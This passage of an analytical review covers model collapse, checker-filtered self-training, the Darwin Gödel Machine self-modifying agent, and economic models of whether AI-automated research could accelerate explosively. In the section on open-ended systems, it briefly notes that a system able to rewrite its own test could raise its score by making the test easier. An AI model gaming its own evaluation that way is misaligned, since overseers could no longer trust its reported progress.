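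| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The last column never passes 1.65, even though by round 100 only 1 percent of the accumulated data is real.

Later work qualifies these results, and part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses it whenever performance degrades as more synthetic data enters training over time, and reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause this. A loop that settles at a worse level has therefore collapsed only under the second definition. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a case of this kind, in which an image generator receives a fixed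 share of fresh real data every round. Truncation error in the generation process is enough by itself to make the model drift progressively away from the true distribution.

Accumulation prevents collapse only if the estimation problem is sufficiently regular, according to a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). The 2026 paper also notes that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a training objective that ignores the words a model predicts with high confidence. It reports that models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse began.

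None of these conditions makes a model better than its data. At best, the loop preserves what the first model learned from people. In the regression example, the error rises to 1.64 times the first model's even when data accumulates.

### What a checker adds

Filtering the output changes how accuracy develops from one model to the next. Suppose a model writes programs and the company trains the next model only on those that pass unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results. If a correct program passes with probability u and a wrong one with probability v, the filter multiplies the odds of a correct program by u/v each round. Without a filter, u equals v and the odds stay the same. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, a model that starts at 10 percent correct goes to 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent over four rounds, without people having to write any more programs.

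In Zenil's notation, a filter assigns a weight to every possible output, and ordinary training then reproduces the weighted distribution. The relative entropy between the filtered and unfiltered distributions measures the size of this shift in bits. For a perfect filter, it equals $\log_2(1/g)$, where g is the share of outputs that pass. This is 3.3 bits when g is 10 percent and 0.15 bits when g is 90 percent. As the model masters a fixed set of problems, g rises and training on them shifts the model less, so further progress needs harder problems.

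A filter also cannot select an answer that the model never produces. If the tests omit a case, training reinforces a program that fails only in that case as much as a correct one.

Formal proofs and games have checkers that are close to ideal. Proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows, and the rules of a game determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the rules to score games it played against itself, and it reached superhuman play in chess and Go without learning from any human games. In principle, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position. Self-play adds no facts beyond those rules, but it works out some of their consequences, which the network can then use.

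Zenil compared open and closed loops in a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits. A learner received the first eight bits and had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed loop, where it added its own predictions to the evidence, it ended with 53.8 percent accuracy on later bits, little better than guessing. When it received one true bit per round from a random position, accuracy reached 99.0 percent. When it could ask for the bit it was least sure of, accuracy reached 100 percent, and it found the rule after about five rounds on average. The learner's rule fitted the accepted evidence perfectly in all three conditions, so that fit could not be used to tell which loop was working.

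Zenil calls the source of true bits a verifier, but it supplies the right answer instead of judging a proposed one. Singling out one of the 11,250 candidate rules takes 13 or 14 yes-or-no answers, more than the eight bits could provide. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of fresh data than for the value of checking.

### Generating and verifying

Many tasks have no outside checker, but a model can still judge its own answers. This can help because checking is often easier than solving, as with a sudoku. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after judging them, minus the accuracy of everything it generates. If a share g of its answers to a question is correct, and its own judgement passes correct and wrong answers with the probabilities u and v, the gap is

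$$\frac{g(1-g)(u-v)}{gu + (1-g)v}.$$

The gap is zero if the model's answers are all correct, if they are all wrong, or if its ratings don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The gap is negative if the model rates wrong answers higher than correct ones.

The formula also gives a reason for improvement to level off. Repeated training drives g towards one on questions where u is larger than v, and towards zero on questions where the model prefers a wrong answer. If the model prefers the right answer on 70 percent of the questions, accuracy levels off at 70 percent, because the answers to each question no longer vary and a filter has nothing to choose between. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models. Without new information, self-improvement typically stopped after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity, probably because answers became less diverse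 as models converged on incorrect answers to some questions.

A related account, known as sharpening, holds that repeated self-improvement narrows the gap between generation and verification until none is left to exploit. The initial gap depends on the task. An earlier test found no gap on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control what a model had learned and found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. The paper also cites tasks on which models generate better than they verify.

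Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with signals higher in the ranking. They cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that, without external feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. By 2026, almost every new system they surveyed in this line of work tied its self-criticism to an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source, which made the systems somewhat less autonomous but more reliable.

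### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for realistic AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and is more likely to pick high scorers with few descendants. The agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own program. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because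 a later change may build on it. The language model stays the same throughout.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On the full set of tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent had scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. A lower score on the full set is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

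The discovered changes included viewing files by line instead of whole, and making several attempts at a task and using a model to select the best. The changes also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the evolved program scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0 percent.

In one comparison, the original agent made every modification, so the agents could improve but the agent modifying them stayed the same. Scores rose early and then quickly tapered off, while the full system continued to find better agents. This is evidence of feedback, since better agents also made better changes. It does not show how strong the feedback was, because growth rates are hard to infer from a score capped at 100%.

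Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They acknowledge that the fixed language model limits what changes to the surrounding program can achieve. They also assume that an agent's coding score reflects its ability to improve itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on this assumption and guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent.

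By Chen and colleagues' definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine performs bounded self-refinement, because it changes its own program but the benchmark and the rules for choosing agents stay fixed. Other systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls them fully open-ended. Chen and colleagues' definition is stricter, since it also requires that there be no fixed external standard. Removing that standard removes the ceiling it imposes but makes progress harder to establish, because a system that can rewrite its own test can raise its score by making the test easier.

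### Zenil's case against closed loops

Zenil uses the theory of collapse to argue against an intelligence explosion. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Zenil reasoned that a self-improving AI must eventually rely on its own output, so the share of real data in its training falls towards zero. Zenil claimed to prove that collapse is then inevitable, whatever the architecture. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results for accumulating data already contradicted this, because the error there stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero.

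A later version corrects the claim. With unlimited samples and a model that can represent any mixture, the gap between the model and the true distribution shrinks to nothing if the shares of real data over all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the original gap remains. Sampling noise makes the requirement stricter. If every round adds an equal amount of random error, the error grows even with the first set of shares.

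Zenil's revised argument is narrower and stronger. Training by imitation reproduces whatever distribution it receives, so when a model imitates itself, nothing in the training moves it toward better output. By the data-processing inequality, processing a fixed body of data also cannot add information about the world that produced it. Zenil now concedes that this theorem does not rule out progress, because more computation can expose structure that was already in the data, but still claims that self-improvement needs a test whose result is not determined by the model's current beliefs.

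This limits a system only if imitation is its sole training objective and it receives no outside signal, such as fresh data, measurements, proofs or test results. A judge trained on the system's own output would not count as an outside signal. AI companies, by contrast, train models on problems with checkable answers, and their datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. When an AI agent proposes a better training method, the company can train a model with it and measure that model's error on human text. Zenil accepts that systems with such tests fall outside the argument, and that such a system could be highly autonomous while still seeking evidence from the world.

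The argument is stronger when a company uses one model to judge another on work that no program can check. Zenil reports how 26 language models continued simple sequences of digits. Models from the same family deviated from the reference rules in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29). The comparison was exploratory and the task artificial, but the result is consistent with the worry that a judge may share the errors of the model it judges.

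AI research contains both kinds of work. A company can find out within minutes whether new training code runs faster, but it may need years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues add that someone must first choose which ideas are worth testing, and a better checker does not make that choice.

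## Diminishing returns to AI research

A company that tests each change to its training method on data from outside the model can keep making progress, but only if it finds changes that pass the test. Finding them tends to get harder because each idea can be discovered only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points to two easy gains that AI researchers have already made. They removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Later gains will probably take more work. But AI systems that do research also add to the workforce, so progress speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

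### The Jones model

The standard way to describe rising difficulty comes from the growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wrote it for technology in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each researcher is.

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by $2^\lambda$, where the duplication parameter λ is at most one. The multiplier is usually less than two because teams working at the same time may run the same experiment or lose time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52 percent faster, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast.

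The difficulty parameter β is positive if ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of $\delta L^\lambda A^{-\beta}$. If the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A divides this rate by $2^\beta$. With β = 0.5, researchers who improve a technology by 10 percent a year will improve it by about 7 percent a year after A has doubled and 5 percent a year after A has doubled again. With a fixed workforce, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β, which is below one for any positive β.

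A constant number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth in this model. As Ord recounts, Jones's explanation for the steady growth of real economies was that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the population supplied more researchers. The growth rate of A stays constant if the growth of $L^\lambda$ exactly offsets the growth of $A^\beta$, which means that

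$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L$$

where $g_A$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of technology and of the workforce.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times A doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To see why, separate A from L in Jones's equation and integrate, which gives

$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta\delta\int L^{\lambda}\,dt.$$

Suppose the workforce has grown exponentially for so long that the starting level no longer matters. Each time L doubles, the total work ever done also doubles, the integral grows by a factor of $2^\lambda$, and A grows by a factor of $2^{\lambda/\beta}$. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, A doubles 1.2 times, growing by a factor of 2.3.

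*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a theoretical case for treating r as roughly constant over some range. People find the easier ideas first, so finding ideas at a steady rate takes growing effort. Each idea also tends to improve software by a proportion, such as halving training costs, so a steady stream of ideas produces exponential growth. These two rates need not be equal, so doubling effort could bring half a doubling of efficiency or several doublings.

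### AI as the research workforce

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips C. If A measures how much research labour each chip supplies, the total workforce is L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

This is the basic growth equation with k = $\delta C^\lambda$ and

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

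The new term λ appears because each improvement makes a larger workforce available. The exponent is above one exactly when λ is larger than β or, since β is positive, when r = λ/β is above one. Data on human researchers are therefore evidence about automated research. If each doubling of cumulative human effort has more than doubled efficiency, the same returns would make AI research accelerate once AI supplies the labour.

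Growth can accelerate without full automation. If AI and human researchers are interchangeable and AI supplies a share s of their combined labour, a one percent rise in A increases that labour by s percent. The exponent is then 1 + λs − β, which is above one when s exceeds 1/r. For growth to accelerate, AI has to supply more than half of the labour if r = 2, and more than 83 percent if r = 1.2. If r is below one, no share is large enough.

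Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
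|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. If the research needed for each doubling of efficiency triples each time, it outgrows the workforce, which only doubles, and progress slows. If it rises by half each time, the doublings get shorter, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. The returns to research, r, are about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. If the research needed exactly doubled each time, r would be one and every doubling would take two months.

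An r of exactly one seems unlikely, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could still keep progress close to exponential by putting up barriers whenever AI seemed to be moving too fast and removing them whenever it slowed. Many countries did something similar during Covid, when they tightened and relaxed their rules and kept each infection causing roughly one more.

### Four values of the difficulty parameter

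In the Jones model with AI labour, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Take λ = 0.6 and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, then take these times:

| β | r | p | Ten doublings | The tenth alone | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 200 months | 31 months | never |
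| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 120 months | 12 months | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 90 months | 6.4 months | 179 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 56 months | 1.8 months | 64 months |

With r = 1.2, growth is singular, but the curve takes almost 15 years to reach infinity and hardly looks explosive for much of that time. The first five doublings take about 52 months, compared with 60 for a steady exponential. With r = 2, the first thousandfold improvement takes 56 months, and the infinitely many doublings after that take eight more months in total.

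Whether r is above one determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down from its initial pace. The length of the first doubling sets that pace, and the length of every later doubling scales with it. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, the r = 1.2 lab would finish ten doublings in seven and a half months. Eth and Davidson use one month for illustration, because the chips that trained the first AI able to automate research could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Even with r = 0.7 and a one-month first doubling, they calculate that successive doublings would take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a 32-fold improvement within a year. Although progress is slowing in that case, the lab achieves in ten months what the r = 1.2 lab with a 12-month first doubling achieves in more than four years.

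The value of λ also matters. If λ and β are both half as large, r is still 1.2, but the exponent falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and ten doublings take 103 months instead of 90. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use λ = 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for its value. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than human researchers do, because copies of an AI can share databases in ways that people can't share memories. That would raise λ and strengthen whichever tendency r produces.

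### Estimates from past research

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the number of staff at leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of about 1.07. The efficiency estimate relies mainly on a study of how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. These computation figures were inferred from the prices of openly available models. Because that evidence covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency.

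*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating such relationships, and much of the later work starts from its results for software. It estimates r at 0.83 for chess programs and gives a median estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. The image recognition estimate measures research effort by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, and compares it with the falling amount of computation needed to train a system. Eth and Davidson report the paper's other central estimates as 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

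Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to AI research in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They found considerable support for returns above one, but the estimates are so uncertain that, taken together, they fall on both sides of one.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
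| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, including new abilities | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software on fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

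The range for language models lies entirely above one, and all the other ranges include one. The rows aren't independent, since Eth and Davidson rely on the vision estimate of 1.4, as do Davidson and Houlden. The chess result is the lowest but probably the least relevant to current AI, because the programs behind it didn't use deep learning.

Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. American programming jobs and computer science degrees both grew by around 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

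Their overall range of 1 to 4 is a judgement. They start from the estimates for particular fields and allow for two kinds of gain those estimates leave out. Fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or making it produce text faster may contribute up to a factor of two on top of better training. New abilities may contribute another factor of two.

Davidson and Houlden make their adjustments one at a time, in both directions:

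| Reason for the change | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also allow more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing (× 0.75) | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can automate research (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

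The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections happen to cancel. Davidson and Houlden assume it could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58 percent chance that the true value is above one.

### Other industries

Evidence from outside software is often taken as a reason not to expect an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research. With research effort held constant, the elasticity of progress with respect to the level of technology is well below one.

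That elasticity is 1 − β, which leaves out the extra labour that AI would supply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that historical estimates for software are also below one on this measure. Software differs from wheat in that better software can increase the number of researchers working to improve it.

Research on computer hardware has had high returns even as it has become harder. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. These are probably overestimates, because some of the improvement came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than research. Even so, returns far above one didn't lead to runaway progress in chips, because the chips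 could not do the research themselves.

Still, Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software so far. If software becomes more like those fields as it matures, r will fall, and they try to allow for this in their last correction.

### Headcount and research effort

A count of researchers gives every author or employee equal weight, but if a field expands quickly, the average newcomer may be less productive than the people already there. If this reduced the growth of real research effort in Tadepalli's calculation from 1.24 doublings a year to one, his estimate of r would rise from 1.07 to 1.33. If AI tools had instead made each researcher 20 percent more productive every year, effort would have grown faster than headcount, and r would be 0.88. Modest errors in measuring effort can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

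It is also unclear which researchers to count. Thousands of people publish papers on computer vision, but a much smaller group may account for most of the gains. If the two groups grew at different rates, the estimate of r depends on which one is used. Another problem is that r is defined in terms of cumulative research, while many calculations use the current number of researchers. The two grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. When hiring speeds up, cumulative research grows more slowly than headcount for a while, so dividing by the growth in headcount makes r look too low.

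Eth and Davidson accept that the uncertainty in the computer vision estimate is wider than the published range, because researcher quality may have changed or another measure of effort may fit better. They rely on estimates from several fields being around or above one. Using several fields reduces the risk from errors specific to one dataset, but not from an error that all the datasets share, such as leaving out computation.

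### Growing compute

The computation available for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers. An estimate that divides efficiency gains by headcount therefore attributes the effects of both to the researchers alone.

Estimates that count only researchers, and leave out experimental compute, could greatly overstate the returns to research. Suppose that researchers double every two years, experimental compute doubles every year, each contributes half of the research input, and the true returns, λ/β, are 2. Research input then grows by 0.75 doublings a year (half of 0.5 plus half of 1), and efficiency by 1.5. An analyst who counts only researchers divides 1.5 by 0.5 and gets returns of 3. If AI then increases only the labour and the compute for experiments stays fixed, labour's half share reduces the true returns from 2 to 1, which is exactly the threshold.

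Davidson and Houlden include the labour share in their definition of r. Their central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give λ/β = 2.4, which they multiply by a labour share of one half to get r = 1.2.

Eth and Davidson's first answer is that better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls in proportion to gains in efficiency, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them, and returns in the example go back up to 2. They concede that this may not hold if useful experiments keep getting bigger. When the best models are far larger than GPT-3, researchers may learn little about them from an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3.

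Eth and Davidson also argue that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small tests can sometimes replace large ones. A large AI workforce could remove bugs before a test starts, choose the most promising tests and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. It could also turn to methods such as prompting, which need little compute. These savings are plausible, but Eth and Davidson have not measured their combined size, and they lower their best guess for fixed hardware, the case that matters in a software intelligence explosion, to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, unlike the range of 1 to 4 that later papers usually quote.

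Davidson and Houlden make a smaller correction for experiments, from 4 to 3. They reason that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run many more of these than before, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. If so, extra compute contributed less to past progress than its growth suggests.

### Extrapolating past returns

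Larger computers also let researchers discover algorithms that work only at a certain scale. Such an algorithm is easy to miss until somebody has enough chips to try it, and then it may be among the first things they find. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale that others had already explored.

Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to correct for what researchers gain from larger hardware. The ratio comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which looked only at the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate as a guide to what researchers could achieve without larger hardware. They acknowledge that it is imperfect, because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance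 shrinks over time instead of staying the same.

Returns must also fall eventually because any given set of chips has some best possible software. Once research reaches that limit, it can bring no further progress, so r is zero. Eth and Davidson argue that the limit is probably far above the level of the first AI able to automate research. They estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly $10^{26}$. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be roughly a hundredfold improvement, and nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible learner. They add that the sooner AI can automate research, the less r will have fallen by then.

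Acceleration can still be short when the limit is distant, because growth starts to slow once r falls below one, well before r reaches zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement in software. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten tenfold improvements away, r drops below one after software has improved about 46-fold. Progress at the lab in the r = 1.2 case above would then stop accelerating after five or six doublings and never come near the singularity. If r started at 2 with the same limit, acceleration would continue until software had improved 100,000-fold.

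### Efficiency and new abilities

The condition r > 1 applies to the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do, while most of the historical estimates measure the compute needed to train a model. Eth and Davidson defend using the training estimates by citing OpenAI's results for image recognition, where the compute needed to run a system halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months. They also argue that a company can use better training methods to build a more capable model instead of building an equally capable one with less compute, and would do so whenever the more capable model was more useful for research.

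Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling of software if it increases AI's total research output by as much as running twice as many copies would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They choose 2, which doubles their initial estimate of r. Without this step, and with the same proportional corrections elsewhere, their final estimate would have been 0.6. Their central case for acceleration therefore depends on how many additional researchers an improvement in researcher quality is worth, which nobody has measured in an AI company.

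Ord thinks estimates based on efficiency alone are too low, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more than making it more efficient. A model that allows only efficiency gains therefore gives something like a lower bound on what they could achieve.

Tadepalli objects that the Jones model adds up all research labour into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, more copies of an AI can't make up for abilities it lacks, and high returns in efficiency won't be enough to sustain acceleration. Tadepalli therefore separately measures the share of research tasks that AI can perform and its efficiency at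 those tasks, and requires both to improve fast enough.

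## Limits set by compute and by tasks AI cannot do

Gaps in AI systems' abilities matter most when the systems cannot do part of the research at all. If they can write code and run experiments but people still have to decide which projects to pursue, a company must wait for those decisions however many copies of its AI it runs. How much this slows progress depends on how much of the work people still do, and on whether more of the other inputs can make up for a shortage of human work.

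### Why a slow task comes to govern the total

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model automation as a process in which machines take over one task after another. They wrote the model for a whole economy and then applied it to research. Number the tasks of research from 0 to 1, and let x(i) be the amount of work that goes into task i. Total research output is

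$$Q = \left[\int_0^1 x(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same whatever the amounts. When σ is very large, Q is close to the ordinary average of the x(i). When σ is one, Q is their geometric mean, and as σ approaches zero, Q approaches the smallest of them.

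For example, take two equally important groups of tasks, each starting with one unit of work. AI takes over one group and does more and more of it, while people continue to supply one unit to the other. Total output is then:

| AI's work | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

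With σ at 0.5, output never exceeds 2. The exponent inside the integral is negative whenever σ is below one, so a task that receives an enormous amount of work adds almost nothing to the integral, and the slow tasks determine output.

Economists call a similar effect Baumol's cost disease. Farming became so productive that food got cheap and agriculture shrank as a share of the economy, while services that were hard to speed up took a growing share. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people do almost none. People still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are indispensable.

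Aghion and colleagues expect σ to be below one because economies have accumulated machines for two centuries without explosive growth. If σ were above one, research would not need people, and accumulating more machines would produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms themselves. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would look rapid while the improvable procedure still used a lot of compute, which they call a growth spurt. Some procedures are also close to their own limits. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

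### The ceiling on research capacity

When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it can move to the tasks that remain. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and L the number of human researchers. If AI labour is unlimited and σ is below one, the automated tasks drop out of the integral. The people spread themselves over the remaining tasks, with L/(1 − α) on each, and the formula gives

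$$\bar{Q} = \left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

This is the most research the company can do until AI learns to do more of the tasks. As a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, it comes to:

| Share automated (α) | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
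| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

At 90 percent automation and σ near zero, the ceiling is 10 because ten times as many people now work on each remaining task. With a higher σ, abundant automated work also partly makes up for scarce human work. The value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. Tadepalli uses it as a baseline but says that nobody has estimated σ for tasks within AI research. At 0.83, the top of GATE's range, the ceiling at 90 percent automation would be about 760,000. The limit could therefore be modest or hardly matter, depending on the true value of σ.

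Reaching the ceiling also takes a lot of AI labour. The next table gives AI labour as a multiple of the human staff, with σ = 0.61.

| AI labour | Capacity at 90% automated | Capacity at 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 959 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | about 370 | about 134,000 |

If α stops rising, research capacity levels off and the feedback through AI labour fades. Progress then follows the Jones model with a fixed workforce, and the growth rate falls. Aghion and colleagues therefore find that a one-time increase in automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

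Efficiency could still rise a great deal. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2. If capacity then jumps straight to a ceiling of ten times its starting level, progress is at first about four times as fast, and efficiency has to rise 16-fold before the growth rate falls back to where it started. If the ceiling is 370 times the starting level, progress is at first 35 times as fast, and efficiency has to rise about 1,200-fold. A few tasks that AI cannot do would rule out infinite growth, but people living through such a jump might not be able to tell it from unbounded growth for some time.

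The ceiling also rises if AI keeps taking over tasks. If it takes over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises by 11 percent a year when σ is near zero and by 31 percent when σ is 0.61. Aghion and colleagues show that a constant number of human researchers can then sustain exponential growth, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. They take the pace of automation as given. If better AI also speeds up automation, growth could accelerate even though some tasks always remain for people. Chan and colleagues consider this possible, citing indirect evidence that sufficiently fast automation could overcome the limit set by tasks that are hard to automate.

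### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to test its ideas. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether limited compute would hold back a software intelligence explosion. The main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace the workforce in the Jones model with a combination of research labour and research compute. They combine the two using the constant-elasticity formula, so σ here measures how easily labour replaces compute. They then ask what happens if AI can do all the labour while the number of chips stays fixed.

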